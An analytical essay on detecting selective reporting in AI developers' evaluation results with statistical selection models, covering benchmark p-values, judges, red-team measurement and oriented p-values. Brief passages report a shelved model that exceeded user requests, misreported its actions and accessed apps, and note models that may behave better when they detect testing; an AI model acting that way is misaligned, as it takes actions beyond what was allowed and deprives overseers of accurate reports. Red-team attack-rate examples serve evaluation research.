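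For hazardous results, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out the sensitive details, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. In the documented example, OpenAI withheld only part of a test. It published example questions from a 2024 study of whether AI could help people create biological threats, with the sensitive parts removed. If a developer withheld an entire score, outsiders would struggle to judge its motive, because a high score on a test of weapons knowledge could be both dangerous to publish and bad for the company's reputation. The independent body's statement would help them tell whether the developer was protecting the public or its reputation.

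LMArena does not publish results for unreleased models. This policy applies regardless of score, but developers can use the scores to decide which variant to release, so the published results can still be a biased selection. Other evaluators do publish results for unreleased versions. SecureBio tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model's release in April 2026 and published a summary of the results, which included the finding that the model outscored all the human experts on SecureBio's fixed-question tests.

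The same policy also causes delays, because a variant that is eventually released can have a score before the public sees it. Counting missing results too early will therefore include some that are only late. Delays are also hard to measure afterwards, because the test date may not be recorded. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which gathers evaluation results from 35 developers, uses a data format in which that date is optional.

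Finally, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, though some of the harder ones still are. If a developer drops a saturated benchmark, the missing score is probably high.

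Faults in a benchmark are a weaker explanation for a missing result, because developers often keep using benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark. More than 60% of its mentions in Baack and colleagues' dataset came after this finding. Dropping a faulty benchmark only after a model does badly on it is still selective reporting.

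## Do AI evaluations have comparable p-values?

A selection model needs a p-value for every published result, all calculated the same way. AI evaluations rarely come with p-values, and calculating them requires choices that can change the answer enormously. The most important is the choice of null hypothesis, the claim that the p-value tests. Drug trials usually test the null hypothesis that the drug works no better than a placebo, but benchmark scores have no such default. As Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a model's score usually means little except in relation to other models' scores.

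### Four null hypotheses for one score

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 four-option biology questions correctly. On separate sets of 500 similar questions, the developer's previous model scored 75% and a competitor's model scored 82%. The developer believes that a true score of 85% would indicate dangerous knowledge. The table shows four one-sided p-values for the same 80% score, each defined so that a small value favours the developer.

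| Null hypothesis | Comparison score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The model is guessing | 25% | Below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| The model is no better than its predecessor | 75% | 0.03 |
| The model is no better than the competitor's | 82% | 0.79 |
| The model has reached the risk threshold | 85% | 0.001 |

Chance performance is a poor null hypothesis for a selection model. Almost any modern AI model can beat guessing on a benchmark of this size, so almost every result would have a tiny p-value, whether or not the developer wanted to publish it.

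The previous model is a better comparison if the developer wants to show progress. But a developer that releases a small update every month will tend to get larger p-values than one that releases a big update every year, even if both improve at the same rate. Comparisons with a competitor's model depend on timing, because the competitor can release a better model a month later.

The risk threshold reverses the direction of the test, since a low score is now reassuring. The p-value also depends on which hypothesis the analyst starts from. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. To rule it out, an analyst assumes that the model has reached the threshold and looks for evidence against this, which gives the p-value of 0.001. To rule it in, the analyst assumes that the model is below the threshold, and the p-value becomes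 0.999. Neither test is much use with little data. If the model had answered 16 of 20 questions correctly, also a score of 80%, the p-value for ruling out danger would be 0.35.

### The number of questions

Even with one null hypothesis throughout, the p-value depends heavily on the size of the benchmark. Suppose a new model scores 83% and its predecessor scores 80%. If the two runs are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

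√(0.80 × 0.20/n + 0.83 × 0.17/n)

where n is the number of questions in each run. With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.9 points and the two-sided p-value is 0.44. With 12,000 questions, the standard error is 0.5 points and the p-value is about two in a billion, well below 0.00000001. The 3-point gain becomes significant at about 1,300 questions.

Real benchmarks vary in size almost as much. The programming test HumanEval has 164 questions and the mathematics test MATH has 5,000. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, has fewer than 100. In a selection model, a 3-point gain would count as a null result on one benchmark and very strong evidence on another, even though the two may look equally impressive in an announcement.

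### Pairs, clusters and repeated runs

Developers often give two models the same questions, so their scores are not independent samples. Both models tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Miller recommends using these shared patterns to calculate a smaller standard error:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

With 1,000 questions, a rise from 80% to 83% has a two-sided p-value of 0.08 if the two models' runs are independent. If both models answer the same questions and the correlation r between their scores on individual questions is 0.5, the p-value falls to 0.015.

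Related questions have the opposite effect. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into many languages. A single error in interpreting the passage may make all of a model's answers about it wrong, so ten such questions contain less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for these clusters increased the standard error of a score by 10% on one benchmark, 88% on another and 205% on a third. If clustering increased the standard error of the 3-point gain by 88%, the p-value would rise from 0.015 to 0.19.

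Repeated runs matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from using one set of questions instead of another equally good set. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can't exceed two thirds however many answers are averaged.

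Averaging and pairing work especially well together because pairing removes much of the data noise. Wang calculated how large a difference two typical models with around 50% accuracy would need on HumanEval to reach p < 0.05.

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Separate samples, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
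| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

A 5-point gain could be significant or far from it, depending on how the developer ran and analysed the test. Chandrahas warns that an analyst who treats repeated answers to the same question as answers to separate questions will underestimate the standard error, which makes the result look too precise.

Data noise counts only if the score is meant to measure more than accuracy on the questions in the test. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions. If one model always answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another always answers 52, the second is certainly better on those 100 questions. But Wang points out that if the aim is to measure general ability,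 each model's score has a standard deviation of about 5 questions, so the difference is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

Published error bars do not solve these problems, because developers and benchmark builders calculate them in different ways. According to Wang, Terminal-Bench's intervals include only the variation between runs, not data noise. The intervals in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models treat the models as separate samples. Miller adds that these intervals do not account for clustering, so some are probably too narrow.

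Outsiders usually need only two scores and the number of questions to calculate the standard error for separate samples. They need each model's answers to individual questions to calculate the paired version exactly, but Wang offers a way to approximate it. On most of the benchmarks studied, the paired standard error of the difference between two similar models was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For the 3-point gain on 1,000 questions, this approximation gives a p-value of 0.02, close to the 0.015 above. It assumes one answer per question, and Wang tested it only on benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong.

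### Judges and multiple comparisons

Many safety tests use an AI model to judge whether a response is harmful, and a different judge might give a different score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 responses from four models to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences in the overall strictness of three AI judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. The wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

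Adding questions does not reduce the error from relying on a single strict or lenient judge. In Messing's studies of safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53% to 70% too small. If a result appears to be three standard errors from zero, its two-sided p-value is 0.003, but a correction of this size would raise it to between 0.16 and 0.37. That correction may be too large for a comparison between two models, since some of the error cancels out if the same judge scores both.

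Comparing several models raises a different problem, because with many tests, luck alone could easily produce a significant difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) analyses a dataset of six models, which form 15 possible pairs. Chandrahas's software adjusts the p-values to account for every comparison the analyst ran, not just those they might want to report. One of its methods multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, so with 15 comparisons, 0.01 becomes 0.15. A developer that mentioned only three comparisons might multiply the same p-value by 3 and report 0.03.

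The correct adjustment therefore depends on the denominator, which outsiders don't know. Selection models avoid this problem by using unadjusted p-values, but an analyst has to check that the published p-values are unadjusted.

### Why larger gains come with larger standard errors

Andrews and Kasy's method of separating selection from true effects assumes that true effects are independent of standard errors. AI benchmarks probably violate this assumption, because the standard error of a score depends partly on the score. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points for a model that scores 50% and 0.6 points for one that scores 98%. The second model can also improve by at most 2 points, so its standard error and its possible gain are both small.

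Suppose a new model halves its predecessor's error rate on three 500-question benchmarks, and the developer publishes all three results. The table shows the gains in percentage points and in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The standard errors treat the two models' runs as independent.

| Old score | New score | Gain in points | Standard error | Gain in log-odds | Standard error |
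|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

In percentage points, the least precise result shows the largest gain. Withholding nonsignificant results would create the same pattern, so a selection model could indicate that results were missing when none were. In log-odds, the least precise result shows the smallest gain, so a selection model could fail to detect real withholding. Changing the scale doesn't make the standard errors independent of the true effects here.

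Hard tasks for AI agents are expensive to build and run, and Wang notes that leading benchmarks of this kind often have fewer than 1,000 tasks. These benchmarks may also leave models the most room to improve, in which case some of the largest gains will have large standard errors. But when a benchmark is so hard that every model scores near zero, both the gains and the standard errors are small.

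Analysing similar benchmarks in separate groups would help, but one developer's announcement may contain only a handful of results in each group.

### The same model under two test setups

The software around a model can matter more than any of these statistical choices. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The benchmark puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling them the rules or the goal. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) explains that the perfect score required a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to figures from the benchmark's creators quoted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

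ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups, which ARC Prize also used in September to test an earlier version of the model. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on its earlier work. The earlier version scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one.

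These four scores allow four comparisons between the same two models.

| Setup for GPT-6 Astra | Setup for GPT-6.2 Astra | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | +7.6 points |
| Adapted | Adapted | +0.1 points |
| Standard | Adapted | +37.3 points |
| Adapted | Standard | −29.6 points |

The last two comparisons are not valid measures of progress, but an analyst who didn't know the setups could make them by accident. Adding tasks to the benchmark would not help, because the gap between setups is not sampling error. It would only make the p-value for a misleading comparison smaller.

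Even within one setup, the developer can choose how much reasoning the model does. GPT-6 Astra's standard score was 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Its adapted score was highest at the "high" setting, at 99.9%, and was 98.6% at maximum effort.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both numbers on launch day, so readers could see what difference the setup made. When a developer runs a benchmark itself, readers may see only the setup it chose. A p-value for progress over the previous model makes sense only if both models used the same setup, or if the setup is part of what the developer claims to have improved.

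### Red-team results

Red-team exercises are even harder to fit into a selection model. Attackers often learn from each failure and change their approach, so their attempts are not independent. They may also stop once they find a serious weakness, which makes the number of attempts depend on the results.

The number of successes also depends on the attacker's effort. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker will achieve about 1% of its goals with one attempt at each, and about 39% with 50 independent attempts at each. If two developers test equally safe models against 100 goals, one with a single attempt per goal and the other with 50, they can expect about 1 and 39 successes. A standard test comparing those counts would give a p-value below one in a billion.

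Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in published research. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one was judged on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

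The judge's errors can also create a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each produce harmful responses to half of all attacks. A judge is 80% accurate on both, but it wrongly flags more harmless responses on one and misses more harmful responses on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. With 1,000 attacks on each system, that difference would have a p-value below one in a billion.

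Some red-team results can still support a p-value. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful responses. It uses likelihood ratios, but the same assumptions also give p-values. Suppose a model produces no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts. If its true rate of harmful responses were 1%, this result would have probability 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.005, so the test is strong evidence that the rate is lower. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability would be 0.59, so the test is almost no evidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

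Testers can calculate a p-value from adaptive attacks if they repeat the whole campaign. Suppose each campaign would break into an unsafe model 90% of the time. If three independent campaigns all fail, the p-value for the hypothesis that the model is unsafe is 0.1³, or 0.001. Testers need to know the 90% figure, which they might estimate by trying the same method on models known to be unsafe. The calculation is also invalid if the model can distinguish tests from normal use and behaves better in tests, since all three campaigns could then fail for the same reason.

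| Result | Can it support a p-value? |
|---|---|
| Success rate on a fixed set of attacks, one attempt each | Yes, with an allowance for related attacks |
| Success rate with several attempts per goal | Yes, but only for comparisons with the same number of attempts |
| Outcome of an adaptive campaign | Only with independent repeats of the whole campaign and a known success rate under the null hypothesis |
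| Number of weaknesses found in an open-ended search | Not without a fixed procedure and a measure of effort |
| One reproducible failure | Not usefully |

A single reproducible failure can still be important. If the question is whether a model can ever explain how to make a weapon, one accurate explanation answers it. Chouldechova and colleagues call such findings existence proofs, and they do not object to this use of red-teaming. But a selection model cannot rank existence proofs by p-value.

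### Do developers act on p-values?

A defender of selection models could reply that an analyst needs only the p-value that the developer acted on, because the weight function describes a decision about publication. If a developer always compares its new model with its previous one and publishes the significant gains, the p-values for comparisons with competitors or chance are irrelevant.

The available evidence suggests that developers usually decide which results to report without relying on p-values. Miller, who works at Anthropic, describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which companies put the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is significant. Chandrahas describes common practice similarly. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra emphasised high scores and described the model as state-of-the-art in several fields. Some academic work also leaves out uncertainty.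 *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting evaluations, and its example reports have no column for standard errors.

This evidence is indirect, because it concerns how people present results rather than how companies choose which ones to publish. A developer might run significance tests internally and leave them out of the announcement. No study seems to have examined this choice directly. One could test it by collecting many published comparisons and looking for a sudden jump in their number as the model's lead over its competitor grows. The jump should be at a lead of about two standard errors if developers select for significance, or at the point where the model ties its best competitor if they want it to rank first.

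The monotone selection model could still hold if developers selected results by rank. An AI model that ties with its best competitor has a one-sided p-value of 0.5 in that comparison, whatever the standard error. If developers publish only first-place results, the weight function therefore has a single drop at 0.5. The analyst would have to use one-sided p-values and know which competitor and test setup the developer had in mind.

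Selection by score is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer publishes every gain of at least 3 points over its previous model. It would publish a rise from 80% to 83% on 200 questions, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.22, but not a rise from 80% to 82% on 12,000 questions, which has a p-value of about 0.00004. This is the reverse of what the monotone model assumes, because the withheld result is the stronger evidence. If all the benchmarks were about the same size and difficulty, larger gains would generally have smaller p-values, and the assumption would be much safer.

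Dangerous-capability tests can also use fixed score thresholds. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, for example, a score of 0.81 exceeds the company's 0.80 threshold whether its standard error is 0.01 or 0.10. Preregistered trials, such as Hong and colleagues' study of novices, are the clearest exception.

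## Are unfavourable results always the ones withheld?

Developers sometimes have reasons to withhold good results as well as bad ones, and what counts as a good result depends on the evaluation. The monotone model assumes that selection always favours small p-values. Rufibach derives this from the premise that larger effects are more likely to be published than smaller ones. That premise makes sense if a large effect is good news for whoever decides what to publish, but in many safety tests a large effect is bad news.

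### What a small p-value means for the publisher

On a capability benchmark, a small one-sided p-value is evidence that the new model beats the old one, so the developer has reason to publish it. Dangerous-capability tests usually reverse this incentive. Suppose a developer compares novices who use its model with novices who don't, on tasks that resemble steps towards building a weapon. A small p-value is evidence that the model helps people do harm. A developer that wants its model to look safe would rather publish a large p-value, so the weight function would rise with the p-value.

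Whether a red-team result is favourable depends on who publishes it. A developer wants attacks on its model to fail, but academic researchers who have invented a new attack want it to succeed.

| Result | A small p-value is evidence that | Weight if the publisher withholds bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's capability benchmark | The new model is better | Falls as p rises |
| Developer's dangerous-capability test | The model helps with serious harm | Rises with p |
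| Developer's red-team exercise | Attacks succeed too often | Rises with p |
| Researchers' test of a new attack | The attack works | Falls as p rises |

If the true weights rise with the p-value, the monotone constraint makes the estimated weights equal. An analyst who fitted the model to dangerous-capability tests could therefore find no selection even if the developer had withheld most of the alarming results.

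Developers also have reasons to publish alarming results. Reporting a dangerous capability shows that the developer looked for it, and also advertises how powerful the model is. For example, a high score on a test of finding software flaws might worry governments and attract security companies. Anthropic published two virology scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 above the level it treats as notable, so it does not withhold every result of this kind, but two published scores cannot show what share it withholds. No study seems to have measured whether the incentive to publish alarming results is stronger than the incentive to withhold them.

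### Fields that prefer null results

Selection in favour of null results is well documented in tests that researchers hope will find nothing. Economists often run placebo tests, which repeat the main analysis where there should be no effect, such as in a period before a policy began. A significant result suggests that the research design is flawed. *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals* (Dreber, Johannesson and Yang, 2023) examined 377 papers from 11 journals. With no real effects and no selective reporting, 2.5% of the placebo tests should have been significant in the same direction as the paper's main result, but only 1.29% were. This implies that researchers were about half as likely to publish these results as nonsignificant ones, or less than half as likely if some of the tests did pick up real effects.

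The preference may be weaker for placebo results in the opposite direction, which some authors take as support for their design. These results made up 1.82% of the tests, which is not significantly different from either 2.5% or 1.29%.

For *Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process*, Snyder and Zhuo (2023) collected nearly 30,000 tests of this general kind from 893 economics articles. They paid special attention to balance tests in randomised trials, which check whether the treatment and control groups were similar at the start. Randomisation makes every p-value equally likely, so 15% should fall below 0.15. Far fewer did, and Snyder and Zhuo estimated that about a third of the p-values in that range were missing.

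Their method gives a range because the missing p-values could have disappeared in two ways. Suppose that only 10% of published p-values are below 0.15. If authors left tests out, they must have removed 37% of the low p-values. If they instead adjusted the analysis until the p-value rose above 0.15, they must have changed only 33%, because each adjustment also adds a p-value to the higher range. In an earlier working paper, *Sniff Tests as a Screen in the Publication Process* (2018), Snyder and Zhuo made stronger assumptions and estimated that 46% of significant balance tests were missing. Only about one in ten of these reflected a real flaw in the study.

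Biologists seem to do the same. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) looked at experiments in behavioural ecology that tested whether the groups differed in some unwanted way, such as body size. Only four of 250 articles reported a significant difference, when chance alone should have produced at least 12 or 13. Chuard and colleagues consider selective reporting the simplest explanation, but they could not rule out "reverse p-hacking", in which researchers adjust the data until an unwelcome difference stops being significant.

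These studies could measure selection because randomisation or the test's design indicated how many significant results to expect. Dangerous-capability tests have no such baseline, since nobody knows in advance how many models are dangerous.

Studies of drug side effects are a closer parallel. Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of inverse publication bias in safety outcomes*, tested 277 meta-analyses for signs that trials finding harm were missing. Two one-sided tests flagged 13.7% and 16.2% of them. This is weak evidence, because the tests used a significance threshold of 0.1 and so would flag about 10% by chance. But the typical meta-analysis included only 13 trials, so they could easily have missed real selection. Xing and colleagues also cite a 2015 analysis of Cochrane reviews with a much clearer result, in which findings of no harm were 78% more likely to be included than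 findings of harm. This is equivalent to a relative weight of 0.56 for findings of harm.

Ignoring the direction of selection would have been seriously misleading here. One of the tests flagged 80 meta-analyses in its two-sided form, but in 57 of them the pattern ran the wrong way, as if trials finding less harm were missing. The one-sided version did not flag those 57.

A similar problem affects Andrews and Kasy's analysis of 22 estimates of how mass deworming affects children's weight. Nonsignificant estimates seemed to be 2.5 times as likely to be included as significant ones. The standard error was 1.9, so the data are also consistent with no selection. When Andrews and Kasy let the probability of inclusion depend on the sign of the effect, the results instead suggested selection against negative estimates. The apparent preference for null results may have come from treating positive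 and negative effects alike.

### How pooling hides selection

If small p-values are more likely to be published in one set of tests and large ones in another, combining the sets can hide both kinds of selection. Suppose a developer runs 100 capability benchmarks and 100 dangerous-capability tests, and half the results in each set are significant. It publishes all 50 significant capability gains and 40% of the other capability results. For the dangerous-capability tests, it publishes all 50 nonsignificant results and 40% of the significant ones.

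The developer has now published 70 of its 100 significant results and 70 of its 100 nonsignificant ones. If the p-values have the same distribution in both sets of tests, the pooled weight function is flat at 0.7. The model can estimate only relative weights, so it would set them all to 1. An analyst would find no selection and a minimum of zero missing results, although the developer withheld 60 results, 30% of the total. More data of the same kind would not help, because the published p-values have the same distribution as the full set.

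The cancellation can mislead even when it is inexact. If 60% of the capability results and 20% of the dangerous-capability results are significant, the same publication rules give nonsignificant results a relative weight of 0.94. The minimum number of missing results would then be about 6, although the developer had withheld 36.

Pooling across developers could have the same effect if one prefers to publish alarming results and another prefers reassuring ones.

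Differences in the true effects can also hide selection. In Snyder and Zhuo's full dataset, about three quarters of the tests were not balance tests from randomised trials, and many of these had very small p-values because they detected real flaws. The combined data therefore had a surplus of p-values near zero and a shortage only between 0.05 and 0.15. In the balance tests alone, the shortage extended down to zero.

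### Oriented p-values

An analyst can prevent this cancellation by using oriented p-values, which are one-sided and calculated so that a small value always favours the developer. For a capability benchmark, this is the usual p-value for an improvement. For a dangerous-capability test, it is the p-value for ruling out the danger, such as the 0.001 calculated earlier for a biology score of 80% against a risk threshold of 85%.

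Snyder and Zhuo mention similar proposals in economics, which would require authors to show that any flaw in a study is smaller than some threshold. Under such a rule, finding nothing significant in a small test would not be enough to rule out a serious flaw.

In the pooled example, a dangerous-capability result that was significant at the 5% level has an oriented p-value above 0.95. The table shows what happens to the 200 results, assuming for simplicity that no capability result has an oriented p-value above 0.95 and no dangerous-capability result has one below 0.05.

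| Oriented p-value | Capability results published | Dangerous-capability results published | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 50 of 50 | None obtained | 1 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.7 |
| Above 0.95 | None obtained | 20 of 50 | 0.4 |

The weights now fall as the p-value rises, which matches the monotone model's assumption. Dividing the reported counts by their weights gives 50/1 + 70/0.7 + 20/0.4 = 200 results, so the minimum number missing is 60, which is correct.

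The analyst would also have to estimate the distribution of the latent results, which here form two clusters, with strong capability gains at one end and worrying safety results at the other. A single normal distribution would fit them badly. Andrews and Kasy note that both the true effects and the chance of publication may differ between topics or research designs, in which case their model applies only within each category. Analysing each kind of evaluation separately would therefore be safer. The p-values would still need to be oriented, because otherwise the monotone constraint would hide selection against significant findings of danger.

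To orient a p-value, the analyst must judge which result the developer wanted. This is easy for a mathematics benchmark but hard for a test of hacking skill, because that skill is both a selling point and a risk. An analyst who chooses the direction after seeing which results were published could make selection appear or disappear. The analyst should therefore fix the direction for each test in advance and, for ambiguous tests, report the results both ways.

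Sometimes neither orientation of the p-value gives a monotone weight. A developer might publish its most reassuring and most alarming results and leave out the dull ones in between. The weight would then fall and rise again as the oriented p-value increased, and a monotone fit would flatten the rise. Two-sided p-values would suit this case only if the developer valued the two extremes equally.

### Publishing the best of many variants

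One common kind of selective reporting fits the monotone model very well. Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best score, as happened with the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues found from one company. Let z be the number of standard errors by which a variant's score exceeds the true mean that all the variants share. The developer publishes this score only if the other N − 1 variants all do worse. Each of them does so with probability Φ(z), so if their errors are independent, the chance of publication is

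w(z) = Φ(z)^(N−1)

The one-sided p-value is p = 1 − Φ(z), so the weight equals (1 − p)^(N−1), which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the p-value rises. With 27 variants, a score two standard errors above the mean has a 55% chance of publication, and a score at the mean has a chance of about one in 67 million.

Because all the variants are equally good, their p-values before selection are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average weight is therefore

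∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(N−1) dp = 1/N

Each published score represents N scores obtained, so the lower bound is N − 1 missing results per published score. Here the lower bound equals the true number because the largest weight is actually 1.

An analyst who knew the correct p-values could estimate N directly. If the developer does this at n separate releases, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

N̂ = n / Σᵢ[−log(1 − pᵢ)]

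and its standard error is about N/√n. A single release reveals almost nothing, since the standard error is as large as N itself. With 25 releases, the standard error would be about a fifth of N. The estimate will be too low if the variants answer the same questions, because their errors are then correlated and the best score stands out less.

The larger problem is that outsiders don't know the variants' true mean, so they can calculate p-values only against something else, such as the previous model or a competitor's. Suppose the developer publishes the best of 10 variants at each of many releases, and the variants are truly two standard errors better than the previous model. If the analyst calculates p-values against that model, the formula will give more than 1,000 variants per release, because it treats real progress as luck. If the analyst instead uses a competitor's model that is two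 standard errors better than the variants, the formula will give less than one variant per release, which suggests that the developer withheld nothing.

The weight function stays monotone when the comparison changes, because a higher score still has a better chance of publication. But the latent p-values are no longer spread evenly, so the analyst has to estimate their distribution as well as the weights. Faridani proves that this can be impossible from the published scores alone.

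### Decisions that ignore the p-value

Some results go unpublished for reasons unrelated to their p-values. A developer might publish nothing about nerve agents, whatever the tests show, because the details could help an attacker. The results on other subjects would show no sign of selection, and the lower-bound count would leave out every test on nerve agents. If the developer withheld only the high scores on these tests, that would be ordinary selection, regardless of the motive.

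A decision about one result can also remove many others. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the tests showed the model might do more than a user had asked and misreport its own actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision publicly, so the company did not hide that the model had fallen short.

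GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, probably had good capability results. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. When a developer shelves a model like this, strong benchmark scores can go unpublished because of the model's results on a different test.

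The effect on the published record depends on whether more capable models are more likely to fail alignment tests. Suppose a developer builds ten models and shelves two that fail. If the two have typical capability gains, the published average is still accurate, though a selection model would not count the missing results. But if the two improved by 9 points each and the other eight by 4, the published average would be 4 points when the true average was 5. The developer would have withheld its best capability results, so the weight would rise with the oriented p-value, contrary to the monotone assumption.

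The alignment results would be selected in the usual direction, since only models that passed would have published scores. If the developer keeps retraining and retesting a model, some of those passes may be due to luck. An unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing each independent test has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. If the developer publishes results only for the version it releases, readers will see the pass but not the earlier failures.

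## How would the model be fitted to AI developers' reports?

An analyst could fit the monotone model to a narrow set of published benchmark comparisons, but would have to reconstruct most of the standard errors and guess how the results depend on one another. A bigger obstacle is that the results come from only about a dozen developers. No published study seems to have fitted a selection model to developers' own reports. The closest application is to academic research that uses machine learning.

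### Brain-disorder classifiers

*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) examines studies that train a model to distinguish patients with a brain disorder from healthy people. Published accuracy in this field tends to fall as the sample grows, although more data should improve a model or leave it unchanged. Saidi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which researchers tune a model to the quirks of its test data, and to selective publication of high scores. Both biases are strongest in small samples.

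They model the accuracy that a team obtains with n samples as

accuracy = A + αn^β + w

Here A is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data, and αn^β is the shortfall from having limited data (α and β are both negative). The last term, w, is normally distributed, with a mean that represents overfitting and a standard deviation that represents chance variation. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold, which can depend on n. This resembles Hedges's 1984 model, except that the threshold applies to the score instead of the p-value.

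In simulations, the method recovered learning curves close to the true ones, even when the simulated teams had overfitted to their test data. Saidi and colleagues then applied it to published studies and compared the estimates of A with the results of later, larger studies.

| Task | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later study's accuracy | Later study's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, from brain scans | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
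| Schizophrenia, from brain scans | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism, from brain scans | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The first two of the later results fall inside their intervals. The autism result is well below its interval, so the method may have corrected too little there, or the larger study may have used a harder version of the task.

A model of selection by score may suit AI developers better than a model of selection by p-value. But it relies on many independent teams with samples of very different sizes, and it assumes that nobody publishes a result below the threshold. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) proposes checking the reported results of a new algorithm against a second set of results, which avoids the need to model selection.

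### From announcements to a weight function

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether developers withhold disappointing mathematics results. The analyst could keep the family of comparisons suitably narrow by comparing only each developer's new flagship model with its previous one, on mathematics benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong. The analyst should list the eligible releases and benchmarks before looking at any scores. The names are in the release announcements, but the analyst may have to guess which older model the developer regarded as the predecessor.

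The null hypothesis would be that the new model is no better than its predecessor under the same test setup. If the old score comes from an earlier announcement, the setup may have changed. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shared database of evaluation results, gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 or 48.8 on the same knowledge test depending on the software that ran it. The analyst should drop any comparison whose setups can't be matched, even if few are left.

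Next, the analyst needs the standard errors and can usually estimate them from the two scores and the number of questions. For example, the AIME 2025 mathematics benchmark has 30 questions. A rise from 80% to 90% on it has a one-sided p-value of 0.14 if the two runs are separate samples, and about 0.09 with Wang's approximation for models that answer the same questions. The true standard error could be smaller if the developer averaged several attempts at each question. If the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, the analyst has to guess it.

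Orienting the p-values requires no guesswork for mathematics, unlike for many safety tests.

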